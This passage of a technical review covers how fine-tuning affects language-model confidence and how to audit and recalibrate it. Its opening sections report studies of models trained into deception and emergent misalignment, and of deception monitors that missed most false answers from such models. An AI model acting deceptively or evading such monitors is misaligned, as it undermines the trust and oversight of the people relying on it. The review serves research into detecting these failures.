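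After misaligned training, the model could still recognise deception. It called 95% to 99% of its own flagged answers deceptive, compared with 88% to 95% before. But when asked which of two answers it would be more likely to give, it chose the deceptive one 74% of the time on DeceptionBench, up from 31%. Similarly, the models in *Knowingly Wrong* wrote false answers but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice tests.

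### Detecting deception and predicting errors

Asad and colleagues recommend treating low belief as a warning sign of deception. Their main figures are an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for deception and 0.89 when it didn't, both from models without the misaligned training.

The 0.99 is for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on ThoughtCrime. That figure pools the answers to every prompt. On ThoughtCrime the monitor flagged almost nothing unless the prompt had requested a falsehood, so separating flagged from unflagged answers is nearly the same task as guessing which prompt the model received. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this problem with pooling. However, GPT-OSS still rated the answers it gave when asked for a falsehood at about 0.05 in a new conversation without that request, so the low ratings did not merely reflect the request.

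The figure for deception without a request is more useful. It comes from Qwen, for which belief scored 0.884 on DeceptionBench in the detailed results and 0.864 on MASK. For GLM-4.7-Flash, another open model, belief scored 0.716 on DeceptionBench and 0.825 on MASK. Commitment and token probability both did worse than belief in all four comparisons, with token probability ranging from 0.52 to 0.74. For GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, token probability did better than belief (0.754 versus 0.600), though the monitor flagged only about 30 of its answers.

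None of these figures measures how well confidence predicts correctness. The monitor is instructed to classify an honest mistake as not deceptive, however wrong it is, and true statements as deceptive if the model arranged them to mislead.

A model's belief ratings can identify its deliberate falsehoods without reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, a model gives a hundred answers, of which sixty are right, ten are deliberate falsehoods and thirty are honest mistakes. It rates its belief at 0.1 for the falsehoods and 0.9 for everything else. These ratings distinguish the falsehoods from the other answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is only 0.63, because the thirty mistakes have the same rating as the right answers. If a system keeps only the ninety answers rated 0.9, a third of them are wrong.

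### False answers that receive high belief

Asad and colleagues did measure correctness in one experiment. They took six models that other researchers had trained to give false answers to some factual questions, and compared the models' false answers with their correct ones. They used an answer key to identify which answers were correct.

Average belief in the false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, far above the 0.12 or less for falsehoods that models produced on request. In one model, average belief was 0.87 for the false answers and 0.89 for the correct ones. AUROC for that model was 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for token probability, all indistinguishable from chance, so no threshold on these scores would have reliably picked out the false answers for review.

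In the other five models, both measures still distinguished false answers from correct ones to some degree, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.85 for belief and 0.70 to 0.98 for token probability. So token probability often distinguished false answers better than belief did in models that had learned to answer falsely, although it was a weak detector of deception in Qwen and GLM. The false and correct answers came from systematically different prompts, however, and either measure could be responding to that difference. Asad and colleagues also give no AUROC for these models before the training, so how much the training weakened the measures is unknown.

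The deception monitor flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers. The models' reasoning usually treated them as correct, so it showed no sign of an attempt to mislead.

Asad and colleagues suggest that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. This matches the theoretical prediction that a model can be as confident in a coherent falsehood as in the truth. However, that prediction concerns token probability, which still distinguished true from false answers in five of the six models. A model could also learn to rate its own answers highly without changing which answer it would choose when offered the true one. The multiple-choice check from *Knowingly Wrong* could help distinguish these explanations.

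### The share of wrong answers in the training data

A company's training data will seldom be entirely bad, so it matters how many wrong answers a model can tolerate. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers in a set was 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in coding, where all were obvious. Another language model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions per subject, and a separate set of questions tested for emergent misalignment.

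In finance, health and law, answer quality rose steeply as the share of correct data increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In coding it rose more gradually. Incorrect data harmed conduct less than accuracy. Conduct worsened noticeably in the three non-coding subjects only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and in coding the mixture made almost no difference. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and conduct recover reliably once at least half of the data is correct. This threshold is approximate because they tested only five mixtures.

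The strong recovery at 25% correct is consistent with the label frequencies, since the correct answer can still be the most common one when most answers are wrong, provided the wrong answers vary. GPT-4o's existing knowledge probably helped too, since the model answered between 96% and 100% of the questions acceptably without fine-tuning.

The paper contradicts itself about the effect of small amounts of bad data. The abstract states that training on 10% to 25% wrong answers dramatically reduces accuracy but not good conduct. The results section describes the effect of the same amounts as insignificant for both, while the conclusion describes a dramatic drop in both at 10%. The contradiction is harder to resolve because the paper has no control model fine-tuned only on correct answers. The point marked as 100% correct in the graphs is GPT-4o with no fine-tuning, so any drop between it and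 the model trained on 90% correct answers could come from the wrong answers or from the fine-tuning itself.

Ouyang and colleagues graded what the models wrote but recorded no probabilities or confidence ratings, so their threshold does not show that a model's confidence scores are safe to use as long as half of its training data is correct. Khan and Misri's decision model lost confidence at a noise rate that barely affected its accuracy. The ranking of answers by confidence could also deteriorate at a different point from either accuracy or the level of confidence, and the GPT-4o results do not show where.

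Adding token probabilities to the same test would not settle the question for the best models. The original GPT-4o got at most four of the 100 questions in each subject wrong, so its AUROC would depend almost entirely on where those few errors ranked by confidence.

### Whether overtraining explains the change

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that emergent misalignment mostly results from training for too long. They took 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code as a control. They had each copy complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who betrayed its trust, and counted only the difference between a model's two copies as emergent misalignment.

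Two of the 12 models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed a significant difference with both random seeds. Three more showed it with only one seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models at intervals during training. In the seven runs with an effect, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without a significant difference. That checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so the effect appeared late in learning the task but not always late in the run. In the largest model, misalignment appeared soon after step 8.

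Overtraining does not explain all the results. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without the misalignment. Medical advice is closer in subject to the test's questions about harm and safety, which may explain the difference.

After the training on insecure code, accuracy on the TruthfulQA misconception questions fell significantly in 13 runs, while performance on the conduct test fell significantly in seven. Only five of the 15 affected runs showed both problems, so a company that watches only for bad conduct could miss a decline in factual accuracy. Schreiber and Goldstein don't describe a test of confidence, so their results don't show whether the new errors came with low confidence scores.

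*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* showed that long training can raise confidence even without misaligned data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compared stated confidence on TruthfulQA before and after fine-tuning and found that the Brier score, where higher is worse, generally increased. On one task it increased by 14.7 points with standard SFT but by only 9.1 with a method that adapts the learning rate to the loss. A model's stated confidence can therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the content of the data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* recommends considering the confidence score as well as task performance when choosing a rule for stopping training.

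Overtraining could explain part of the rise in commitment in the misaligned Qwen model. Asad and colleagues trained it on more than four times as many examples as Schreiber and Goldstein used for insecure code, and they evaluated only the final version. If overtraining caused the rise, commitment should increase late in the run, and by a similar amount in a copy trained on the ethical options. The two copies should diverge if the misaligned content was responsible.

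Most of the models for such a comparison may already exist. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that induce emergent misalignment, and for 12 of the datasets they trained a control on the same prompts with acceptable answers. Their tests include roughly 400 questions on hallucination, graded against reference answers. Their hallucination rate excludes refusals, so it could rise just because a fine-tuned model attempts harder questions. Recording the probability of each answer would let researchers compare the AUROC of the misaligned models and their controls. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models went from affected to unaffected when only the random seed changed.

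## Audits of released models and how to read their results

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't compare a model trained on contradictory answers with a matched control. They can still ask a released model questions and check whether accuracy rises when they drop its least confident answers. A company choosing a confidence signal needs the result of that check, but the result is only weak evidence of how the training data affected the model's confidence.

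### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw their answers

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, audited 20 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each model answered 452 two-option questions. After each answer, the model chose KEEP or WITHDRAW, and then whether to BET that the answer was correct. Together, the two choices give a four-level confidence signal.

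Cacioli proposes screening such a signal before computing any ranking measure from it. A model passes only if it withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. If there are enough answers to establish it, a model fails when it withdraws at least half of its right answers or keeps at least 95% of its wrong ones. Fifteen models passed, DeepSeek-R1 failed, and the results for the other four were inconclusive.

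Claude Sonnet 4.6, which passed, was right on 92.9% of all questions and on 96.9% of the half it was most confident about. Accuracy barely rose for two of the models with inconclusive results, from 94.7% to 95.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 94.0% to 94.2% for Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking. Gemini withdrew one of its 24 wrong answers and about 17 of its 428 right ones, so dropping the withdrawn answers left its accuracy at 94.7%.

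DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers. The 24 answers it kept were all correct, but a company that used KEEP as a filter would have sent almost everything to a reviewer. The model bet more often on its wrong answers (five of six) than on its right ones (39%). With the two choices combined, AUROC was 0.32, which looks like a badly inverted signal. Selective accuracy still stayed near 98% at every coverage because only six of the 452 answers were wrong.

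In the first version of the study, from April 2026, Cacioli claimed that the screen predicted which models would gain from withholding answers. He now calls that comparison close to circular, because he computed the screen and the gain from the same responses. He also set several of the screen's rules after seeing these data, so the verdicts describe the 20 models but don't validate the screen.

### A collapse produced by the scoring software

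The April version also reported that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85% on all questions but only 11% on the tenth it was most confident about. The corrected version, from November 2026, withdraws this result.

The original test also had 72 questions that required free-text answers. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) describes how a model first chose whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. R1 declined 71 of the 72. The software recorded these refusals as wrong answers with KEEP and BET, the highest level of confidence. R1 had chosen both KEEP and BET only six times on the other 452 questions, so refusals made up nearly all of the answers recorded at that level.

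A similar error affected a larger audit. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 MMLU questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, the software could not find a confidence figure in 980 of the 1,500 replies and recorded 50 instead. AUROC was 0.53 with those values included and 0.80 on the 518 usable replies, although these are not a random sample of the questions.

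Mistakes like this could easily distort a study of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often changes the format of a model's replies. Suppose the software can read a confidence figure in 60% of the original model's replies and in all of the fine-tuned model's, and it records 50 whenever it can't read one. Fine-tuning will then seem to have made confidence more informative, even if it only taught the model to write the number in the expected place.

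### Why a flat curve doesn't identify its cause

Even if a curve really is flat or inverted, that alone doesn't show that inconsistent training data caused it. The audit has no earlier version of the model to compare with, no control, and no record of what the training data contained. Cacioli mentions training, reasoning mode and the method of eliciting confidence as possible causes of the patterns he found, but does not identify the actual causes.

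How a model is asked for its confidence clearly matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking showed no detectable signal when they had to keep or withdraw answers, but their stated percentages on MMLU had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.75. R1's was also 0.77. Three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw screen but scored only between 0.50 and 0.57 on MMLU. Across the 20 models, the two results were essentially uncorrelated. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so format isn't the only possible explanation. Still, Gemini's training data cannot have removed all information about correctness from the model.

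Other differences in training could also flatten a curve. Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct and Thinking share a base model, but Instruct kept 73% of its wrong answers while Thinking kept 96%. The DeepSeek family showed the opposite pattern, with the reasoning model, R1, withdrawing 95% of its right answers and V3.2 withdrawing 7%. Two pairs are too few to establish what reasoning training does, and the DeepSeek models also differ in other ways.

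### Changes in accuracy that look like changes in confidence

Two models are harder to compare when one is more accurate, because the more accurate one has less to gain from withholding answers. Sonnet 4.6 was already right 92.9% of the time, so it could gain at most 7.1 points, and it gained 4.0. For a model with 60% accuracy, a 4-point gain at 50% coverage would be a tenth of the possible 40 points.

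AUROC doesn't have this ceiling, but it depends on which errors a model makes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 to 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and 0.5 to the other 20, which are also wrong. Its AUROC is 0.83. Fine-tuning then teaches it the 20 answers it was unsure of, and it now gives those 0.9 as well. All 100 answers now have the same confidence, so AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the model gets 20 more questions right and makes no new errors. AUGRC, which takes accuracy into account, improves from 0.08 to 0.05.

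If fine-tuning had instead corrected only the ten confident errors, AUROC would have risen to 1 with no change in the confidence scores. This base-accuracy artefact could hide the harm done by contradictory data. A control trained on consistent answers will probably learn more correct answers than a model trained on contradictions. If the extra answers are mostly ones the model doubted before fine-tuning, the control's AUROC may be no better than that of the model trained on contradictions.

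Cacioli found both kinds of change between generations of released models. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 had given 321 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70, and Gemma 4 got 83% of those questions right. On the rest, Gemma 4's confidence was only 2.7 points lower, so most of the gain came from making fewer confident errors. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 91.

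From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of 80 confident errors made by Opus 4.1, and confidence in the errors it repeated fell by 7.9 points. Cacioli interprets this as better-placed doubt. Some fall is expected when questions are selected for high confidence and then measured again, but the same selection applied to Opus 4.5 and 4.7 produced no fall. However, confidence fell by almost as much on the errors Opus 4.5 corrected, from 85.7 to 77.9. Its confidence seems to have fallen on hard questions in general, without distinguishing the ones it would still get wrong.

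An audit can avoid this problem by computing AUROC only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Accuracy is then identical, so any difference must come from the confidence scores. But this leaves out questions that only one model got right, including any new errors that contradictory data caused. Those questions need to be counted separately, along with the confidence the model gave its answers.

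### Few errors and tied scores

At 10% coverage, selective accuracy on a 452-question test is based on 45 answers, so one more error lowers it by about two points. AUROC uses all the answers, but its precision depends heavily on the number of wrong ones. In Cacioli's MMLU audit, the typical combination of model and subject group had 20 errors, and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC had a median width of 0.20. When he retested GLM-5 three months later with the same prompt and settings, its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76, although 98.5% of the answers to the shared questions were marked the same way. Someone running a fine-tuning study could mistake a change of that size for an effect of the data.

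The keep-or-withdraw test has the same weakness. When Cacioli applied his screen to random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models reliably got the same verdict as on the full set. It takes at least 35 errors to establish that a model keeps nearly all its wrong answers, and ten of the models made fewer.

Tied scores can also make selective accuracy depend on the order of the answers in the file. The median model in the MMLU audit stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, and Gemma 3 1B stated exactly 100 on 96% of them. Suppose 80 of 100 answers have a confidence of 100, and 64 of those 80 are right. Selective accuracy at 50% coverage is computed on only 50 of the 80. If the software takes the first 50 in the file, the result can range from 68%, when the wrong answers come first, to 100%, when the right ones do. Averaging over all possible choices of 50 gives 80%,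 which is the figure to report.

How ties are counted can reverse a conclusion about a whole set of models. When Cacioli tried splitting each model's MMLU answers at its median confidence, 31 of the 33 models passed his screen if answers at the median counted as high confidence, but 28 failed if those answers counted as low.

### Thresholds and test sets

If a company tests its original model on last year's questions and its fine-tuned model on this year's, the results could differ even if the model hadn't changed. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports how often one commercial model was wrong when it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9. The error rate was 3.9% on a set of biology questions, 7.5% on a cybersecurity set, and 38.1% on a set based on the biology literature. The last figure comes from only 21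 answers, with an interval from 21% to 59%, but the difference between the biology and cybersecurity sets, which are larger, is unlikely to be due to chance. A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on one dataset may therefore not do so on another.

Error rates can still differ between languages when coverage is fixed. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a model judged whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages. At 50% coverage, its error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu. In Cacioli's audit, stated confidence also varied by subject, with an average AUROC of 0.75 on applied professional subjects such as law and medicine and 0.66 on formal reasoning. If the test after fine-tuning contains more maths than the test before it, fine-tuning could therefore appear to have made the model's confidence less informative.

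Choosing a threshold on the same questions used to report the result also makes a model look better than it is. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) measured what share of decisions a model could handle at a 5% error rate. Kev-9B could handle 12% with a threshold chosen on the test decisions, but only 2% with one chosen on separate data.

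### Wrong answer keys and the wording of the confidence question

Grading errors can make a model look overconfident by marking its confident right answers wrong. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions and checked every answer marked wrong. The matching software had rejected "Hazell" because the key gave "James Hazell", and one entry in the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles when he won eight. After they corrected the errors and removed one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and both models looked better calibrated.

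They inspected only answers marked wrong, so they would have missed wrong answers that the software accepted. In the free-text questions that Cacioli later excluded, for example, the software accepted 2.7141 when the correct answer was 2.7183. About half of the 168 errors it recorded were also right answers that it had wrongly rejected.

The wording of the confidence question affects the scores even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues asked the two models to rate their existing answers again, once with a paraphrased prompt and once by asking for the probability of being wrong. Confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.93 with the paraphrase and to 0.91 with the reversed question, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.92 to 0.94 with the paraphrase. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these AUROC changes may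 be noise, but the threshold crossings don't depend on the number of errors.

Which signal works best also depends on the questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a model's own check of its answer with average token log-probability. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions, using the self-check reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, it reduced the rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summed log-probability gave a lower rate of 37.5%. A study that tested one signal on one dataset could therefore have found self-checking either very helpful or only slightly helpful, depending on the dataset.

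A model can give the same answer in every sample and still be easily misled. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. The agreement score was 1 for every question, so it could not have been used to predict which answers would stay correct. If fine-tuning made a model easier to mislead, agreement measured without the misleading context might not change.

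### Questions on which people disagree

Every question so far has had one right answer, even if the key got it wrong, but some questions don't. If a customer returns shoes that have been worn twice and whose sole has started to peel, some of the retailer's staff will call them defective and others will call them worn. A model's probability of 0.6 for "defective" may accurately reflect that disagreement. Whether the return window is 14 or 30 days is a different kind of question, because only one of those windows is in force.

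Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that the usual calibration test goes wrong on questions like the one about the shoes. They used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 votes on whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They imagined an oracle that outputs the exact vote shares, so if 60 out of 100 people choose "follows", the oracle gives that answer 0.6.

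Scored against the majority vote, the oracle is always right, but its average confidence is only about 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned for the task, had an accuracy of 74% and an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. By this measure, the perfect description of human opinion is the worst of the three. (The dataset consists of pairs on which earlier annotators had been divided, so the problem would be smaller on ordinary questions.)

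Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares directly. For a question $x$ with model probabilities $f_c$ and vote shares $\bar\pi_c$, their main measure is

$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \bigl|f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)\bigr|$$

If people split 60/30/10 across three labels and the model predicts 90/5/5, the distance between the two distributions is 0.30. The oracle scores zero because it matches the human split exactly. RoBERTa averaged 0.26, and temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.22, so most of the apparent improvement in calibration did not bring the model closer to human opinion.

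A later reply, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), keeps ECE but scores each answer against a label drawn at random from the annotators' votes. An answer with 60% of the votes then counts as right 60% of the time, so the oracle is perfectly calibrated. This measure suits a company whose customers will judge each decision by their own opinion.

The choice of label also affects ranking measures such as AUROC. The oracle makes no errors against the majority vote, so its AUROC can't be computed. Against randomly drawn votes, AUROC can be computed, but even the oracle scores below 1. If half the questions split 90/10 and half split 60/40, its AUROC is 0.70. A fine-tuned model that scores 0.70 on such questions is already ranking its answers as well as possible.

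In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators were most confident on items they labelled unanimously and less confident on divisive ones. Models don't reliably show this pattern. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between the uncertainty of image classifiers and human disagreement. For language models, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that training usually rewards predicting the majority label, which does little to make a model reflect how annotators were split. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) instead trains a model on the majority label together with a confidence score that reflects how many annotators chose it.

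Contradictory training labels can be errors to correct, or they can reflect real disagreement that a model should learn. A test that treats every contradiction as an error will penalise a model for learning how divided people are.

### A fair before-and-after test

A developer who wants to know whether contradictory records have made a model's confidence less informative could proceed as follows.

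1. Write the test questions before training, some on topics that the records contradict and some on topics they don't, and put the same questions to every model. Have people who can't see which model gave an answer check the key, along with a sample of answers marked right. Where the checkers disagree for good reasons, collect more votes and score those questions separately against the vote shares.

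2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the contradictory records and a matched control on an equal number of consistent ones. Test the original model too, but judge the effect of the contradictions by the difference between the two copies.

3. Repeat both trainings with several random seeds. If the change in PRR varies between seeds as much as it did for Llama on translation in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, five runs of each kind would still leave a standard error of about 0.07 on the difference.

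4. Record several confidence signals for the same answers, such as token probability, agreement between samples, P(True) and stated confidence, and ask for the last two in at least two wordings. Refit any probe for each model. Exclude refusals and replies without a readable score, and report how many there were for each model.

5. Report accuracy, a ranking measure and a calibration measure. AUROC and selective accuracy at a coverage chosen in advance will serve for the ranking, with ties averaged. Next to ECE, give average confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error. Repeat the AUROC comparison on the questions that both copies got right or both got wrong.

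6. Plan the size of the test by the number of errors. With 100 wrong answers and 400 right ones, an AUROC near 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. To get a confidence interval for the difference, resample the questions many times, using the same resampled set for both copies, and report the variation between seeds as well.

7. Give the results for contradicted topics, for other topics and for everything together. The combined figure is necessary because contradictions can leave the order within each topic intact and still spoil the order between topics, as in the earlier example with refund and shipping questions.

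## Recalibrating confidence after fine-tuning

A test like this can show that fine-tuning changed the level of a model's confidence, the ranking of its answers by confidence, or both. A developer can correct the level with a small set of freshly labelled answers, but if the ranking has become less accurate, the developer needs a different confidence signal or more training.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

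Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a single number $T$ before they become probabilities. For raw outputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the new probability of option $i$, as Penso (2025) sets out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which makes the model less confident. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer usually picks the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the right answers in labelled data the model didn't train on.

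Suppose a fine-tuned model answers yes-or-no questions about refunds, and the developer labels 200 new answers. The model is right on 80 of the 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 66 of the 100 with a confidence of 0.80, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 14.5%. A temperature of 2.12 lowers the confidence of 0.95 to 0.80 and the confidence of 0.80 to 0.66, which brings ECE close to zero.

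Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can't fit every pattern of errors in confidence. If 75 of the second group had been right, the best temperature would be about 1.83, which gives scores of 0.83 and 0.68 for answers that are right 80% and 75% of the time. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits the step function that comes closest to the observed outcomes without decreasing as confidence rises. Here it would map 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.80 to 0.75. However, it needs more labelled answers than temperature scaling and can give many answers the same score.

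Now suppose 85 of the second group had been right, making the less confident answers more accurate. Isotonic regression can't give them the higher score, so it pools the two groups and assigns 0.825 to every answer. The scores are then perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use them to choose which answers to check.

### Temperature scaling with several options

With two options, temperature scaling keeps the answers in order. With three or more, it can swap answers whose scores are close. Dividing the raw outputs by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Take $T = 2$ and two questions with three options each:

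| | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Question 2 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Question 1 starts with higher confidence than question 2 but ends with lower, because flattening raises the probability of two sizeable alternatives to its top option, whereas question 2 has only one. Such swaps seem to matter little in practice, since Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged. A developer can rule them out by applying the temperature to the final confidence score, treated as a two-way probability of right or wrong. The rescaled score always increases with the original score, so the order of the questions can't change.

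### A separate correction for each topic

When contradictory labels affect only one topic, confidence can still rank answers correctly within each topic but misrank them across topics. In the earlier refund and shipping example, wrong labels lowered confidence from 0.95 to 0.577 for easy refund answers and from 0.60 to 0.413 for hard ones, while shipping answers stayed at 0.95 and 0.60. No single rescaling can put the easy refund answers back above the hard shipping answers.

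Rescaling the confidence scores for refund answers separately from the rest can restore the original ranking of answers. With clean labels for some refund answers, the developer can map 0.577 back to 0.95 and 0.413 back to 0.60. Selective accuracy at 50% coverage then returns from 77.5% to 95%, and AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. This works because the correction uses the topic as well as the score. The developer has to know which topics are affected and have labelled answers for each.

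### Calibrating with noisy labels

Wrong labels in the calibration set make a good model look overconfident, so ordinary temperature scaling lowers its confidence too far. This may be part of what happened to Laya, the decision model that Khan and Misri calibrated on noisy labels.

Penso shows how to avoid this when the noise rate is known. Recalibration doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong, only the average accuracy in each confidence bin. Let $A$ be the true accuracy in a bin, $\tilde{A}$ the share of answers that match the noisy labels, $\epsilon$ the share of labels replaced by one of the other $K-1$ options, and assume each wrong option is equally likely. An answer can match its label because both are right, or because the answer is wrong and the label happens to be wrong in the same way:

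$$\tilde{A} \approx (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}(1-A)$$

Solving for $A$ gives the estimate

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\tilde{A} - \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}}{1 - \epsilon - \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}}$$

With four options, 20% noise and a match rate of 72.7%, the estimated accuracy is 90%. The developer then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these corrected accuracies.

Penso tested the method on medical image classifiers rather than language models. The classifiers had trained on clean labels, but 20% of the labels in the calibration set were wrong. The table gives the results for one network design, using a version of ECE whose bins each contain the same number of images:

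| Images | No calibration | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Corrected scaling, noisy labels | Ordinary scaling, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

In all three cases, ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no calibration. The corrected version did about as well as scaling on clean labels on two of the datasets and somewhat worse on skin lesions.

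The correction also increases sampling error. In a bin of 100 answers with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points with clean labels and about 6 points with noisy labels and the correction. The developer therefore needs roughly four times as many noisy labels for the same precision.

The method is less reliable when the noise rate is unknown. In a second experiment, Penso trained the networks on noisy labels too and estimated the noise during training. With 20% noise, the corrected method had an error of 2.6% on colon tissue, compared with 12.3% for ordinary scaling. On skin lesions its error was 6.5%, better than the 19.1% from ordinary scaling but worse than the 4.8% with no calibration. On the full chest X-ray set with 5% noise, its error was 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary scaling. More than 60% of those images show no disease, and Penso knows of no reliable way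 to estimate the noise when one class is so common. Company records may well be just as unbalanced.

A more serious problem arises when the calibration labels come from the same records as the training data. The correction assumes that, for any given true answer, errors in the labels are unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose the retailer's model always answers "14 days", and a fifth of the calibration labels repeat this outdated rule. The model matches 20% of the labels, and the formula, assuming four options, gives an accuracy of 18%, although the true accuracy is zero. If all the labels are outdated, the model appears perfect. It is then safer to pay people to check a few hundred labels.

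### Refitting a confidence model

If a model's confidence scores rank its answers in the wrong order, labelled answers can still help if the developer uses them to fit a new confidence signal instead of rescaling the old one. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for business documents. Gemini 3 Flash extracts values such as names and dates. A smaller open model that reads images and text is fine-tuned to mark where each value appears on the page. A small neural network then estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the marked location is right. Its inputs include the smaller model's token probabilities and activations, and a check of whether the text inside the marked area matches the value.

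On two new types of form, the confidence network ranked correct locations above wrong ones much less well than on familiar documents. Harikrishnan and colleagues then continued its training on about 120 labelled fields from each new type, without retraining the model that marks the locations. These are the AUROCs on other documents of the same type:

| Confidence in | Form | No new labels | About 120 labelled fields |
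|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Shareholding notices | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Location | Agent registrations | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Value | Shareholding notices | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Value | Agent registrations | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last row got worse, and even 358 labelled fields brought it back only to 0.77. One possible reason is that there were too few errors to learn from. About 86% of the values on the registration forms were right, so 124 labelled fields would contain only about 17 wrong ones.

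Harikrishnan and colleagues also fitted a single temperature to 100 labelled fields. This lowered ECE by between 0.4 and 15.9 points in all eight settings with new documents, but ECE was still between 7% and 35%. AUROC did not change. They add that anyone with those 100 labels could get the same result by moving the acceptance threshold. Rescaling is therefore mostly a convenience for a review queue, though it matters more when people read the confidence percentages.

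After fine-tuning, the smaller model still had the information needed to rank the locations. A linear probe fitted to its activations on familiar documents had an AUROC of 0.49 on the shareholding notices, no better than chance, but a probe fitted to its activations on the notices reached 0.91 on held-out notices. Before fine-tuning, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.92, so fine-tuning seems to have preserved the information but made a probe fitted to familiar documents work much less well on the notices. The figures from before fine-tuning are uncertain because the original model located only 117 fields correctly on the notices. The fine-tuning data weren't deliberately inconsistent, so these results are evidence about repairing a model's confidence after a change of document type, not after training on contradictory data.

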